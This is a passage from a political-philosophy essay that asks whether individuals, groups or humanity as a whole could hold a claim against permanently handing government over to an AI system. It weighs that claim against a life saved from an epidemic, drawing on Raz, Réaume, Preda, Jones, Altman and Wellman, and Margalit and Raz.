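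### Nine men who need a tenth

Kolodny argues that people have no claim that others join in their activities. This objection would apply even if joint self-government were a great good for everyone who took part. Orthodox Jews, for example, need ten men for certain prayers. Nine men who want to pray may badly need a tenth, but they can't demand that a passer-by join them. If Kolodny is right, a citizen cannot demand that others share her political aims or give up their evenings to pursue them.

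This seems a good argument against a claim to joint authorship itself, since no one can be a joint author unless other people cooperate. But an opponent of the handover can make a weaker claim, that no one should stop people from governing together when they are willing to. Suppose ten men already pray together every morning and somebody plans to demolish their synagogue. They can object that he would stop them from doing what all ten are willing to do, without asking him to pray with them.

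The distinction between ending an activity and declining to join it is not always clear. If the tenth man gets bored and stays at home, the prayers end too, and the other nine have no claim against him. Suppose most people gradually lost interest in governing and left one decision after another to machines. The few who still cared could not demand that the others come back. They could object only to the step that made it impossible to start governing again, which is like demolishing the synagogue after the tenth man has left. So Kolodny's objection may defeat a complaint about people giving up on politics, but it does not defeat a complaint about the handover being permanent.

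The comparison also fails because government, unlike prayer, binds people who take no part in it. Those who ask others not to end self-government are also asking them to go on obeying its laws and living with its mistakes. This burden is ordinary for most people but terrible for the woman who will die in an epidemic that human governments would fail to stop. She could say that she would die so that the others could keep their activity going, and nobody asked anything like that of the tenth man. They might reply, correctly, that they didn't cause the epidemic, but she would still die of it under a principle that forbade the handover.

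### Joint self-government against a life

Stilz thinks that if a persistently alienated group already has just treatment and the vote, its claim to self-determination can justify imposing "at least moderate costs" on others but may not justify highly burdensome duties. She says that one person's interest, or a small number's, is not enough to warrant redrawing a border, and she relies on the aggregate interest of many. Pairwise comparison does not allow this aggregation, so each person's complaint would have to succeed on its own.

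This complaint alone could still defeat some proposals. If the handover would only make everyone somewhat richer, many people in working democracies would probably value their part in governing more than the extra money. If that part is as valuable as Lovett and Zuehl believe, a person could reasonably reject a principle that took it away for the sake of comfort.

The complaint is much weaker when set against an early death. The woman who dies in the epidemic loses her part in joint self-government along with everything else in her life. If she loses at least as many years of it as anyone would lose in the handover, her loss includes theirs and much more, so her complaint is stronger however highly people value joint self-government.

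This argument depends on the age of the person the handover would save. Suppose it would save only people in their nineties, who would each live a month longer. A child born today might lose eighty years of joint self-government, and it is not obvious that an extra month of life matters more. But in pairwise comparison the strongest complaint decides, so the argument applies again if, without the handover, the epidemic would also kill one small child.

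Some people say they would rather die than live without self-government, and a few have acted on this. Those few were usually resisting oppression, and the handover case involves none. Someone might still sincerely prefer death to a comfortable life under the system. But generic reasons don't depend on one person's unusual priorities, and her preference would not make the other woman's death less serious.

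Joint authorship may also be worth less in these cases. Lovett and Zuehl don't think people must decide well to author what they do, but they are open to the idea that authorship has value only if people use it well enough. They even consider whether a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored. If so, people who kept power knowing that many would die as a result might gain little from jointly authoring what followed.

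The complaint is more useful when there are several ways to save the woman. Suppose a more limited system would let people govern themselves and overrule them only when their decisions would cause a catastrophe. This would still impair their self-government, though it would be better than having none. Lovett and Zuehl describe a country that freely elects a right-wing party, although a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won, and they think the voters' joint authorship is impaired. If the limited system would stop the epidemic just as well, people's complaints about losing the rest of their self-government would only have to outweigh lesser burdens.

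## Claims that people hold only together

Each person who loses the good of governing together complains on her own behalf, and however great that good is, her complaint is weaker than that of the woman the epidemic would kill. Some philosophers think that people can also have a claim together that none of them has alone. Such a claim might be strong enough to weigh against a life, and contractualists might accept it easily because it rests only on the interests of individual people.

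### Raz's three conditions

Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of these claims in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Peter Jones explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks a group has a collective right when three conditions hold. First, some human interest justifies placing someone under a duty. Second, people have this interest as members of the group, and it is an interest in a public good, meaning one that every member can use without leaving less for the others. Third, no single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

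Canada's constitution contains roughly this kind of right. Parents who belong to a province's French- or English-speaking minority may have their children educated in their own language, but only where there are enough children to warrant it. Réaume and Green (1989), in *Education and Linguistic Security in the Charter*, find this limit plausible, because nobody thinks a province must set up a school system for a single child, but also puzzling, because freedom of expression protects even a person whose opinion nobody shares.

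Raz's third condition conflicts with Scanlon's individualist restriction. If one person's interest in self-government is enough for her to reject a principle permitting the handover, she has a claim of her own, and Raz's third condition isn't met. If no single person's interest is enough, the group may have a collective right, but under Scanlon's original rule nobody can reasonably reject the principle, so the handover violates no duty. Strict contractualists must therefore deny the claims that Raz's definition picks out.

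This conflict arises less often than one might expect, because Scanlon's original rule forbids adding up costs as well as benefits. Suppose a school for one French-speaking child would cost a million dollars a year, or ten cents for each of ten million taxpayers. The child surely has more to lose than any taxpayer, so pairwise comparison seems to require the school, even though nobody thinks the province owes it to her. A contractualist could reply that a principle requiring this school would require many similar projects, and that each taxpayer would have to help pay for all of them throughout her life. Even so, a joint claim matters most when someone on the other side has a great deal to lose, as the woman does in the epidemic.

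Scanlon's revised view, which lets other people's reasons offset an opposing one, comes closer to Raz's. But each person would then be entitled to reject the principle separately, so she would have a claim of her own, though its success would depend on how many others shared it.

### Clean air and a convivial party

One argument for joint claims is based on the kind of good at stake. According to Jones, the Canadian legal theorist Denise Réaume pointed out that individuals can have rights to some public goods. An industrialist who pollutes a town's air arguably violates each resident's right to breathe clean air. All the residents benefit from the same air, but each breathes it separately and would benefit just as much if nobody else lived there.

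Nobody can enjoy the conviviality of a party alone, and the guests create it by enjoying themselves together. Réaume calls such goods participatory and says that the "good is the participation". Friendship and team games are other examples. Linguistic security is similar. Réaume (2010) writes in *Defining Language Groups* that it "cannot be individually enjoyed", because a thriving language community needs many people both to keep it going and to enjoy it.

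Jeremy Waldron called these goods communal in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987). He argued that listing what each member of a group gets from them doesn't capture their value to the members "considered together". In his view, the enjoyment of a convivial party is "primarily a property of the group".

Charles Taylor argued more broadly against the assumption that every value must belong to some individual. According to Rothfork's university teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, Taylor thinks that many experiences are satisfying only because of understandings that people share. We can't describe what is good about playing music or a sport and then ask whether something other than the culture of music or sport might supply it more efficiently. Taylor also thinks that taking part in governing themselves, and not merely being subject to power, is an essential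 part of citizens' human dignity.

If Taylor is right, no system could provide people with self-government the way it might provide clean water. But that leaves open whose loss it would be if self-government ended. A chess player depends on opponents and on a centuries-old tradition, yet she would lose something herself if someone abolished chess.

Réaume infers from the nature of participatory goods that only groups can have rights to them, though she doesn't think that every such good gives someone a right. She accepts that a musician can have an individual right to play in an orchestra without interference, but the right to play as an orchestra must belong to the orchestra. She thinks outsiders must leave the activity alone, and perhaps provide resources that help it continue, but she doesn't think people have a duty to join in.

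Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, rejects Waldron's version of the inference. He thinks Waldron confuses the thing that has a property with the people who benefit from that property. A party is convivial, but the guests are the ones who benefit, just as the members of a democratic society benefit from its being democratic. This seems right, so self-government could be good for each person who takes part even if no one could enjoy it alone.

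### One person's right to a shared good

Even if individuals benefit from participatory goods, they may not be able to have individual rights to them. In *Rights and Participatory Goods*, Morauta (2005) considers two arguments against such rights. Both concern what he calls actualization rights, which are rights that a shared activity take place. Since an activity like conversation needs other people, such a right would require them to take part.

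One argument is that no individual's interest could justify such a demand. My interest in speaking my native language, for example, is probably too weak to oblige anyone to speak it with me. Morauta agrees about this case but denies that a right must be justified by its holder's interests alone. A parent caring for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government, even if the parent's interest would not justify it without the child's.

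The other argument is that participatory goods require people to take part voluntarily, and nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily. Morauta replies with the example of Stephen, a tired trumpeter who would much rather skip his jazz trio's improvisation session. He plays only because he has obligations to the other musicians and his record label, and the session is a success. The trio still enjoys the good of improvising together, so at least some participatory goods are possible even when someone takes part reluctantly.

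Morauta also describes a weaker kind of right, the conditional right, which is more useful to opponents of the handover. It is a right to take part in an activity if enough other people choose to. The right to marry, for example, protects people who want to marry each other without obliging anyone to accept a proposal. A person could similarly have a right to govern together with whoever is willing, and a permanent handover would violate that right.

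One person can hold a conditional right, but that doesn't make the right strong enough to outweigh a life. The parent's case is easy for contractualists because the child can complain on his own behalf. The handover is harder because the other people whose interests might support one person's claim each have only a slight complaint too. Adding their interests to hers would break Scanlon's original rule, even if she alone held the resulting right.

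Jones agrees that the nature of participatory goods doesn't rule out individual rights to them, but he uses an example to explain why we find some of these rights objectionable. Suppose that only one person in a nation has a right that the nation be self-determining. His compatriots should then be part of a self-determining nation only because he is entitled to it. He has a right over their lives that they don't have themselves. Jones concludes that people assign such rights to groups partly because they assume that everyone has equal standing.

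Giving everyone the same right would remove this inequality, but it would let any one of eight billion people insist that humanity keep governing itself, even if everyone else had tired of it. A joint claim is attractive because nobody can press it alone. But contractualists seem unable to use such a claim, because they only count objections that a person can make by herself.

Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, argues that Réaume is right about threshold actions, which are necessary to produce a participatory good, and that Morauta is right about surplus actions, which are not. For Jewish prayers that need ten men, an eleventh man's participation is surplus. If someone turns him away at the door, the prayers go on without him, and he has his own complaint about missing them. If someone locks the synagogue, nobody can hold the prayers.

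The handover resembles locking the synagogue, which deprives each of the ten men of his own morning prayers. Goemans's conclusion that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to participatory goods may seem to fit the handover well, but a defender of joint claims still has to explain what the men have lost together beyond these individual losses.

### Preda's dilemma

Adina Preda argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that sharing an interest cannot give people a claim that none of them has alone, unless we either add up their interests or treat the group as a separate claimant. She discusses Jones's example of cyclists who want safe routes through a city.

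One possibility is that sharing an interest adds to its total weight without changing the interest itself. Suppose each cyclist's interest in safe routes counts as 1, and the burden of building them counts as 5,000. One cyclist alone has no claim, but the interests of ten thousand cyclists total 10,000, which outweighs the burden. Preda finds this reasoning plausible if the number of people affected makes a difference to what people ought to do. She mentions a case, which she credits to Raz, where saving many people from paralysis might take priority over saving one person's life.

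Treating the cyclists' claim as joint would explain why the size of a group matters, but it is still a form of aggregation. A contractualist who forbids aggregation cannot accept the total just because the cyclists are said to hold their claim jointly, and a utilitarian already accepts the total without the joint claim.

Preda thinks this possibility also creates a problem for Raz, who wants rights to explain why people have duties. If the city must build the routes because the total benefit exceeds the burden, that already explains the duty, and adding that the cyclists have a right to the routes explains nothing further.

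The other possibility is that sharing an interest makes the interest itself weightier. An orchestra seems to offer a parallel, because its musicians together produce something more than the sum of their individual sounds. Preda replies that this happens because the instruments play different notes that complement each other, whereas people who share an interest are more like an orchestra playing a single note, which only gets louder as more players join.

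If a new interest did emerge, it would have to belong to someone. It would not be any one cyclist's interest or the sum of the cyclists' interests, which leaves only the group. The group would then be a separate claimant, and its claim would be corporate rather than joint.

Preda applies similar reasoning to Waldron's view that the enjoyment of a party belongs to the group. If Waldron means this literally, the group itself must enjoy the party. If he means only that most guests are having a good time because the others are too, individuals are enjoying themselves in each other's company.

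Preda also considers interests that people have only because they belong to a particular group, such as a nation. Following the philosopher Michael Hartney, she argues that these interests still belong to individuals. If one member stops caring about her nation's independence, another member's interest in it doesn't disappear.

Some defenders of collective rights seem to have accepted the conclusion. Preda says that Raz and Avishai Margalit eventually based the right to self-determination on a group interest whose connections to members' interests are "non-reductive and generally indirect". Réaume treats the group that holds a right as an artificial person. This suggests the middle position is hard to maintain, though other philosophers might still manage it.

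Jones thinks that even when a good is necessarily collective, the interests that justify a right to it can be those of several individuals, whose moral standing is enough for them to hold the right together. This is a coherent account of who holds the right. But when one person's interest isn't enough to justify a duty, Jones still relies on adding up people's interests. He acknowledges that this worries some philosophers, who value rights as protection against utilitarian calculations. They fear for people outside the group, and the woman in the epidemic would be in much the same position.

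### Ways out of the dilemma

A more promising response is that some goods become more valuable to each person when others have them too. The first person to own a telephone can't call anyone, but the same telephone becomes very useful once a million others have one. Similarly, Réaume and Green observe that a larger language community gives its members a wider range of things to do, because more of them are likely to share interests.

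In these cases, sharing strengthens each person's interest as well as increasing the number of people who have it. We don't need to suppose that telephone owners form an entity with interests of its own. Preda therefore goes too far if she means that sharing can never make an interest weightier. But she also points out that when one person's enjoyment depends on another's, the benefits still go to individuals, which limits how much the example can support a joint claim.

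Suppose, as before, that an early death counts as 1,000 and a slight stake in collective control counts as 1, but that governing with others raises each person's stake to 50. In a pairwise comparison, the woman's complaint about dying early is still twenty times stronger. As long as each stake is below 1,000, people could outweigh her complaint only by adding their stakes together. If each stake rose above 1,000, any one person's complaint would outweigh hers, and nobody would need a joint claim. The fact that a good depends on others having it may therefore strengthen each person's complaint about losing joint self-government, but it doesn't create a further claim.

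Another response treats numbers as a condition for having a right, not as a source of its strength. Réaume describes Canadian minority schooling in roughly these terms. A local community must be large enough to warrant a school, but once it is, any member may enforce the right. Contractualists could accept a principle of this form, which might say that whenever enough people are willing to govern together, each of them has a claim that nobody permanently prevent them from doing so. But that claim would still have to be stronger than the woman's claim to be saved. Réaume also worries that when individuals enforce such a right, courts may overlook its purpose, which is to protect a community.

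Defenders of joint claims could instead admit to adding interests together but restrict which interests count. Raz's definition suggests such a limit, because it includes only the interests that people have, as members of a group, in the same public good. Small benefits scattered among unrelated people would not count.

Scanlon's Transmitter Room shows that this limit isn't enough. The football broadcast is a public good, since one person can watch it without stopping anyone else. No single viewer's interest justifies leaving the injured man to suffer electric shocks, but the viewers' combined interests might. Jones sees no reason why a group must have anything in common besides the interest that grounds its right. If Jones is right, the viewers seem to meet Raz's conditions for a joint claim that the broadcast continue, which is the result Scanlon wanted to avoid.

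Requiring the shared good to be participatory would exclude people watching alone at home, but that requirement seems too weak. Suppose a million people are watching the match together at a street party, and the rescuers would have to interrupt it. The party is a participatory good, yet its guests seem to have no better claim than the solitary viewers did. If self-government is different, it is probably because it matters far more to each person than a party does. A contractualist can already count that as part of each person's own complaint.

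Preda leaves open the possibility that if every member of a group takes part in a joint activity, they may jointly hold a right against outsiders who interfere with it. The activity would have to be more than a set of individual actions without being the action of a group agent. Lovett and Zuehl's account of shared intentions does not clearly provide such an activity, because it builds those intentions out of what individuals intend and plan. Even if one were found, the claim would belong only to the people who took part, which would exclude infants and the many others who take no part in government.

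### When the people responsible are members of the group

Since nobody can have a claim against herself, humanity as a whole cannot jointly hold a claim against the humans who bring about the handover. The obvious solution is that everyone else holds it. If 5,000 people build the system and put it in charge, the remaining eight billion or so could jointly object, and their claim would be almost as strong as one held by everyone. It would be a claim by some humans against others rather than by humanity as a whole, but people who care only about individuals may not mind.

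Preda also argues that joint claims cannot survive changes in membership. She compares them to lifting furniture that needs everyone's effort. If every holder is necessary in this way, a joint claim would lapse whenever one of them died or joined the people responsible, and a newborn child could never become a holder. Preda thinks this makes the idea of a joint claim untenable. Jones accepts that each change in membership produces a new right-holding group, but thinks this may matter little in practice if the members' interests remain reasonably continuous. His answer seems better, because movers can replace one another without dropping a piano, provided enough of them are holding it at any moment.

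A gradual handover is harder to describe in this way. If people lost control through ordinary competition, nearly everyone might contribute, if only by buying from the cheapest firm. The group who had done nothing to bring about the loss would then be almost empty.

People who contribute to a collective loss under pressure may still have a complaint about it. Réaume and Green compare speakers who abandon a minority language to victims of a hold-up, who still value the money they hand over. Similarly, someone who uses machines because she can't otherwise compete may still value self-government. So we shouldn't exclude people from the group of claimants just because they contributed to the loss.

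To include them, we could say that for each person, all the others jointly hold a claim that she not help to end self-government. Eight billion people would then form eight billion overlapping groups of claimants, each leaving out only the person its claim is against, so nobody would have a claim against herself. But a single customer's purchases make no noticeable difference to whether humanity loses control, so it is unclear what the others could demand of her. The duty that would make a difference is one that everyone has together. If everyone also holds the corresponding claim together, they again have a claim against themselves.

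People who already govern together might owe duties to one another individually. Marmor points out that nobody can demand someone else's friendship, but friends have obligations to each other. Fellow citizens might similarly owe it to each other not to destroy what they share. Each citizen would then have a separate claim against each of the others, which avoids the logical difficulty but gives up the idea of a joint claim.

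Marmor's own account of democracy offers less help. He doubts that people have a right to political power as such, but thinks that once it exists, each person may have a right to a fair share of it. A complaint about being denied that share, like other complaints about having less say than others, disappears when nobody has any power.

If a company or government carried out the handover deliberately, people could direct their claim at the organisation. Jones reports that List and Pettit believe organised groups can be responsible for what they do, though they would give such groups fewer rights than individuals. An organisation is distinct from its members, so even a programmer who helped build the system could be among those who jointly hold a claim against her employer. This requires believing that groups can have duties, but not that a group's own interests matter morally.

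Finally, the claim could be against the system itself. Because the system isn't human, all humans could hold this claim without holding it against themselves. But an algorithm with no will cannot owe anyone anything, just as a storm that destroys a parliament building cannot wrong the people who met there. A system that could understand reasons and act on them would be more like an occupying power, and people might jointly have a claim that it return control to them.

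That claim would not explain why it was wrong for people to give the system control. It would also be hard to defend if the system were keeping people alive. Suppose the system could return control only by allowing the epidemic to spread again. The woman would object that she would die, and the others would again have to show that their claim to self-government outweighed her objection.

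## Humanity itself as the holder of the claim

A corporate claim belongs to the group as a single entity, so it would avoid several of the difficulties with jointly held claims. Its strength wouldn't have to come from adding up eight billion slight interests, and humanity could hold it against the particular humans who carried out the handover. Even strict pairwise comparison might allow it, if humanity counted as one more party with a complaint. We would then compare the complaint of the woman who would die in the epidemic with humanity's complaint about losing control of its entire future.

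All this depends on whether humanity can hold a claim at all. The philosophers who have done most to defend group claims that don't reduce to individual ones were thinking of states and nations.

### A right that no citizen holds alone

Altman and Wellman think it is inherently wrong to colonise a people or to annex a legitimate state by force, even if the new rulers govern well. They call a state legitimate if it adequately protects its own members' human rights and respects everyone else's. Such a state has a right to run its own affairs, and they argue that this right cannot be reduced to the rights of individual citizens.

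Consent would be the usual way to derive a group's right to self-determination from its members' individual rights. If every citizen had agreed to the state, its decisions might count as an extension of her own. But no modern state has the meaningful consent of even most of its citizens. Altman and Wellman conclude that the right belongs to the members "as a collective body", because they can exercise it only jointly.

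Van der Vossen's *Immigration and Self-Determination* draws the same contrast. On an individualist understanding, a group determines itself when its members exercise their own autonomy together. This suits a voluntary club, where people who lose a vote accept the result by staying, but not a state that most people never chose to join and cannot easily leave. On a collective understanding, a group determines itself when it acts as a whole on its own values, much as an autonomous person does, so even a state that coerces its members can be self-determining.

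Altman and Wellman apply their view to democracy, arguing that its inherent value rests on the collective right and that no individual has a right to democracy. If a state chose another form of government that still protected human rights, it would not necessarily wrong a citizen who preferred to vote.

Altman and Wellman's account of what the right does is the part most useful to opponents of the handover. In their example, Jane and Jack are ordinary parents whose neighbours know far more about education and would make better decisions about the children's schooling. Altman and Wellman think the neighbours should decide against interfering simply because it would wrong Jane and Jack, without weighing the better decisions against the parents' wishes. If humanity had a right of this kind, the system's better judgement would not count in favour of imposing it on humanity. The assumption that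 the system decides well, which badly weakened the complaint about a lost share of control, would therefore be irrelevant here.

According to van der Vossen, however, the right doesn't protect a group against everything that affects its future. Whether Harvard hires Jim makes a great difference to his life, but his autonomy gives him no right to the job. If Canada opened its borders and became so attractive that many Americans moved there, the United States would change, but it would have no right to demand that Canada stop. A gradual loss of control to AI could be similar. Each firm that replaces its staff with machines changes the circumstances in which people make collective decisions, without taking any decision away from them. An outright handover of control is different because it leaves people with no large decisions to make.

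The collective right also includes a right to give up democracy. If humanity somehow chose the handover, respecting its right might mean accepting that choice, unless a group cannot exercise a right by permanently giving it up. So Altman and Wellman's argument works best against a handover that some people impose on the rest.

They think such an act wrongs the state's members rather than the state itself, because on their view only individual lives ultimately matter. Members of a legitimate state have achieved something together, and outsiders who push their state aside fail to respect them for it. Colonised people may have had no chance to build a legitimate state, but if they are capable of it, colonial rule insults them by implying that they are not. A law against women driving would similarly insult every woman who could drive safely.

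The right therefore belongs to the group, but each member can make the complaint. Contractualists can already accept this kind of complaint, since it concerns the member's status. It closely resembles the complaint about being judged unfit for self-government, and it is just as hard to weigh against an early death. We can also explain what was wrong with well-run colonies without an irreducible right. Stilz's explanation is that the inhabitants could not affirm their institutions as their own.

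### Interests of a nation

Another argument for irreducible claims starts from a group's interests. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, give the example of an American moon landing that makes the world admire the United States. The country has an interest in being admired, but it doesn't follow that any American is better off. A group's culture may likewise flourish while its members' lives stay the same. We can therefore say how a group is doing without first assessing how its members are doing.

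Margalit and Raz nevertheless hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals. A steep decline in a group's fortunes has little moral importance if it has little effect on the members. Other things being equal, a larger group's fortunes matter more because they affect more people. By this standard, humanity's interest in governing itself might be irreducible even though all its moral weight comes from individuals and depends partly on their number. A contractualist who refuses to add up complaints would object to giving numbers this role, just as she objects to Raz's joint claims.

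They do depart from individualism in one respect, since they think that belonging to certain groups, and the prosperity of those groups, are valuable in themselves. They also reject the idea that actual or hypothetical agreement between individuals ultimately justifies political arrangements, since people's preferences depend so heavily on the societies they grow up in.

Margalit and Raz don't think self-government is valuable in itself. They reject the popular argument that people need a state of their own to express their national membership in politics, because people can do this in a state they share with other nations. They think a nation has the right to decide whether to have its own state because nations without one often suffer persecution, contempt or neglect, and because their members are best placed to judge the danger. They say leaving the decision to an impartial tribunal would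 be "a far superior solution" if anyone could reliably enforce its rulings.

No such tribunal existed in 1990, but the system in the handover case might be one. It protects every nation from persecution and neglect, and nobody can defy it. Margalit and Raz were discussing only which groups should have states, so they need not welcome a system that decides everything else. They believe political activity should remain open to people, even though most may reasonably ignore it, because it is a valuable opportunity. Someone who lost that opportunity could complain on her own behalf, whatever the loss did to her nation.

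### Whether humanity can act

Some theories of group standing hold that a group can have claims of its own only if it can act. Peter Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Peter French's contrast between people waiting at a bus stop and a company such as Gulf Oil. Any rights the people at the bus stop have belong to each of them individually. Gulf Oil has procedures for making decisions and policies to guide them, so it can form plans, respond to criticism and change course. French concludes that the company is a full moral person, with rights and responsibilities that we cannot divide up among its staff.

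List and Pettit count states and churches as agents because they act with some consistency on beliefs and desires, but they don't think agency is enough for rights, since a robot could have it. They think a group must also be able to take on and honour obligations to others to be a person with rights. In an article written before the one on shared interests, Adina Preda likewise holds that only organised groups with a way of making collective decisions can have rights. She denies that ethnic and linguistic groups have rights as groups, though their members may have individual rights connected with their language or ethnicity.

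Humanity does badly on all these tests. It signs no contracts and has no settled policy on anything. If someone accused it of ruining the oceans, nobody would have the authority to reply for it. The United Nations is the closest to an exception, but its members are states, and most General Assembly resolutions do not bind them. It is an organisation that some humans set up, as Gulf Oil was, and its decisions are not humanity's decisions.

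The handover would not make humanity an agent, even though a single system would have the consistent beliefs and aims that humanity lacks and would act on them for everybody. List and Pettit think that a group's attitudes depend on those of its members, but in the handover case nothing people think can make the system follow them. The system would therefore be a separate agent that governed humanity.

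Another problem with requiring a group to be organised is that people planning a handover could avoid wronging humanity by acting before it had common institutions, or by preventing it from ever forming them. Altman and Wellman's view of colonised peoples suggests a way round this, because a group that could govern itself may deserve respect before it has done so. On their view, any group qualifies for a state if it is willing and able to maintain institutions that protect people's rights, even if its members don't share a culture or ancestry.

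Nobody knows whether humanity is able to govern itself as a single body, and it doesn't seem willing to. Most peoples want to keep their own states, and Altman and Wellman would let legitimate states keep their powers even if sharing them with regional and global bodies had important advantages. Their theory therefore suggests that separate peoples hold the right to self-determination. A handover of power would violate many such rights at once, but perhaps fewer than one would expect, because Altman and Wellman also think most existing states have no right against armed intervention.

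### Whether humanity has interests of its own

On some theories, a group needs only to have interests in order to hold a claim. An infant can suffer injustice before she can make a decision, and Jones reports Keith Graham's view that a group can also flourish or suffer injustice without being able to act.

Dwight Newman's version covers groups ranging from churches to hockey teams. Each is committed to central values, has a structure that determines who belongs, and keeps its identity when members come and go. Its interests lie in whatever is good for it as a group. Humanity has a clear membership and has so far continued as its members have died. Its commitments are harder to identify, since humans take both sides in almost every dispute about values. Even a shared commitment to survival is doubtful, because most people who want to survive are thinking of themselves and those they love,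 and the handover doesn't threaten survival anyway.

Miodrag Jovanović accepts fewer groups. He includes nations and religious communities but excludes companies and trade unions, which owe their existence to law. Humanity doesn't owe its existence to law, so it passes this test. It also escapes a common objection to group rights, that the boundaries between groups are arbitrary because every group contains smaller ones and belongs to a larger one. No larger human group contains humanity. But a group can have clear boundaries, as the people born on a Tuesday do, and still have no value apart from its members.

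Margalit and Raz give a more detailed test. They list six features of what they call encompassing groups, which include nations, some religious groups and some social classes:

1. The group has a common culture that covers many important parts of life.
2. People who grow up in the group acquire its culture, which affects their tastes and opportunities.
3. Membership depends partly on recognition by other members.
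4. Membership is important to how people see themselves and each other.
5. People belong because of who they are and don't have to achieve anything.
6. The group is too large for all its members to know one another.

Humanity clearly has the last two features. It has the third in a way, since people generally recognise each other as human, and those who refused to have committed some terrible crimes. The others are more doubtful. Humanity has no common language, cuisine or style of building. Growing up among humans affects everyone profoundly, but no child could have grown up in a non-human civilisation instead. Margalit and Raz contrast encompassing groups with the fiction-reading public, to which a person can belong without ever thinking about it. Most people belong to humanity in much the same way, and few would mention it if asked who they were.

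One reason is that humanity has no outsiders. Norwegians can contrast themselves with Swedes, but until now humans have had no other party to politics to contrast themselves with. The handover might change this. Colonial rule helped turn scattered communities into nations, and people ruled by a nonhuman system might likewise come to see themselves as one people. Humanity would then have a better case for demanding control back. But the identity on which this claim depended would have formed only after the handover, so the claim could not explain why the handover was wrong when it happened.

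### Rights vested in "mankind as a whole"

International law already treats humanity as the holder of some rights. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the deep seabed outside national waters and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". All rights in these resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and an International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. No state may claim any part of this seabed. Companies can extract minerals and sell them under the Authority's rules, but nobody can sell minerals that are still in the seabed.

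This shows that a group with no decision procedure can have legal rights if somebody else makes its decisions, as a guardian does for a child. The guardian here is an organisation of states. Governments voted on the convention, with 130 in favour, 4 against, including the United States, and 17 abstaining. Individual people had no vote. Someone who thinks the Authority is betraying mankind generally has to persuade a government to object.

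The implications for moral claims are less clear. Lawmakers can give rights to almost anything, and they treat companies as persons without supposing that companies can suffer. Jones suggests that once a reasonably just legal system has given a group a right, violating that right may also wrong the group morally. A firm that mined the seabed without permission might therefore wrong mankind. But mankind's claim against the firm would depend on the law, and no treaty gives mankind as a whole the right to control the future. Someone who objects to a legal handover of that control needs a claim that exists whether or not any law recognises it.

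The convention also doesn't require us to think of humanity as a single entity, because "mankind as a whole" could mean all people, holding the rights jointly. Mining is supposed to benefit mankind, with particular attention to the needs of developing countries. The benefits would go to those countries and the people in them, with none left over for humanity as a separate entity.

The ban on selling off the resources is more suggestive. Whoever manages something on mankind's behalf may not give it away for good. Perhaps governments similarly manage humanity's affairs on its behalf and have no authority to hand them over permanently, however good the terms. This idea is attractive, but restrictions on trustees usually exist to protect the beneficiaries, who here could be individual people, including those not yet born.

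### What a member gains when the group is in control

Suppose humanity does qualify. Kolodny asks what interest an individual has in the collective being in control. The collective can be in control without her being in control, and she may disagree with everything it does.

A puzzle about voting shows how a group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. A council of three agrees to build a settlement on Mars only if it is both safe and affordable. Ana thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Chloe thinks it is affordable but too dangerous, so both oppose building it. Yet two of the three believe that the settlement is safe, and two believe that it is affordable. If the council votes on each question separately and applies the agreed rule to the results, it will build the settlement.

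List and Pettit treat puzzles like this one as important evidence that a group can have a mind of its own. The council has acted consistently on its own judgements, so it may count as autonomous. But Ben and Chloe get a settlement that neither wanted, and it is hard to see how the council's autonomy has made either of them more autonomous.

Lovett and Zuehl raise a general objection to views on which citizens form a group agent called "The People". Such views need to link the People's autonomy to something citizens have an interest in, most obviously their own autonomy. But the People's will is supposed to be distinct from any citizen's will, which makes the link mysterious. The objection is strong, because the features that make a group look like a separate holder of claims also give its members less reason to care whether it gets its way.

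A defender might reply that people identify with their groups. According to Margalit and Raz, people's self-respect depends partly on how highly others regard the groups they belong to. A woman may be ashamed of a war her country started even though she marched against it, and she might be humiliated if a foreign power took over her country and governed it better. This links the group's control to its members' interests, but only through something that matters to each member, and each member can complain of losing that herself.

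A bolder reply is that Kolodny has asked the wrong question. We respect a neighbour's freedom for the neighbour's sake, without asking whether anyone else benefits. If humanity has moral standing of its own, we should respect its self-government for humanity's sake, whether or not any individual benefits. This reply is at least consistent. Preda's dilemma forces defenders of joint claims towards a corporate view, and in *Group rights and shared interests* Preda says that collectivist accounts are more consistent than individualist ones, though not necessarily more plausible. But the reply assumes that things can go badly for humanity without going badly for any human.

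### Losses that are bad for nobody

Value individualists deny this. Michael Hartney, who gave the view its best-known statement, holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value and groups are valuable only for what they contribute to those lives. If he is right and no individual in the handover case has lost anything, then nothing bad has happened.

Hartney thinks this rules out moral rights for groups altogether. List and Pettit, Newman, and Altman and Wellman broadly share his view of value but defend group rights anyway, though in *The Paradox of Group Autonomy* Wellman found it hard to justify holding both positions. One reason Wellman considers for letting individuals run their own lives is that each person usually knows and cares most about her own welfare and is best placed to promote it. Even if this reason extends to groups in general, it doesn't support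 humanity's claim in the handover case, where the system promotes human welfare better than humans do.

Value individualism is easy to believe about small groups. If a football club closed and all its players and supporters were happier at other clubs, it would be strange to feel sorry for the club. Humanity is much larger, but it doesn't have feelings of its own either.

If the last speakers of a language gladly gave it up and their grandchildren were content speaking another, many people would still think something valuable had been lost. Margalit and Raz could agree, and so could Jovanović, since they all value some groups for their own sake. One could likewise argue that if humanity stopped governing itself after making its own history for thousands of years, this might be a loss even if everyone were content.

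Yet a thing can have value without having claims. Flooding the Grand Canyon would destroy something valuable, but it would not be unjust to the canyon. If the end of self-government is bad in the same way, people have a reason to prevent it, but under Scanlon's impersonalist restriction that reason is no ground for rejecting a principle. To show that the loss gives humanity a complaint, a defender of the corporate view would also have to show that people can wrong humanity. The argument from value doesn't show this, because it applies equally well to things that nobody can wrong.

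### Humanity's claim against one of its members

If humanity did have a claim, it might outweigh the woman's claim to be saved from the epidemic. She is a member of humanity, and a group with a corporate claim can hold it against its own members. Opponents of the handover might welcome this result, but people fear group rights mostly because such rights can override the claims of individual members.

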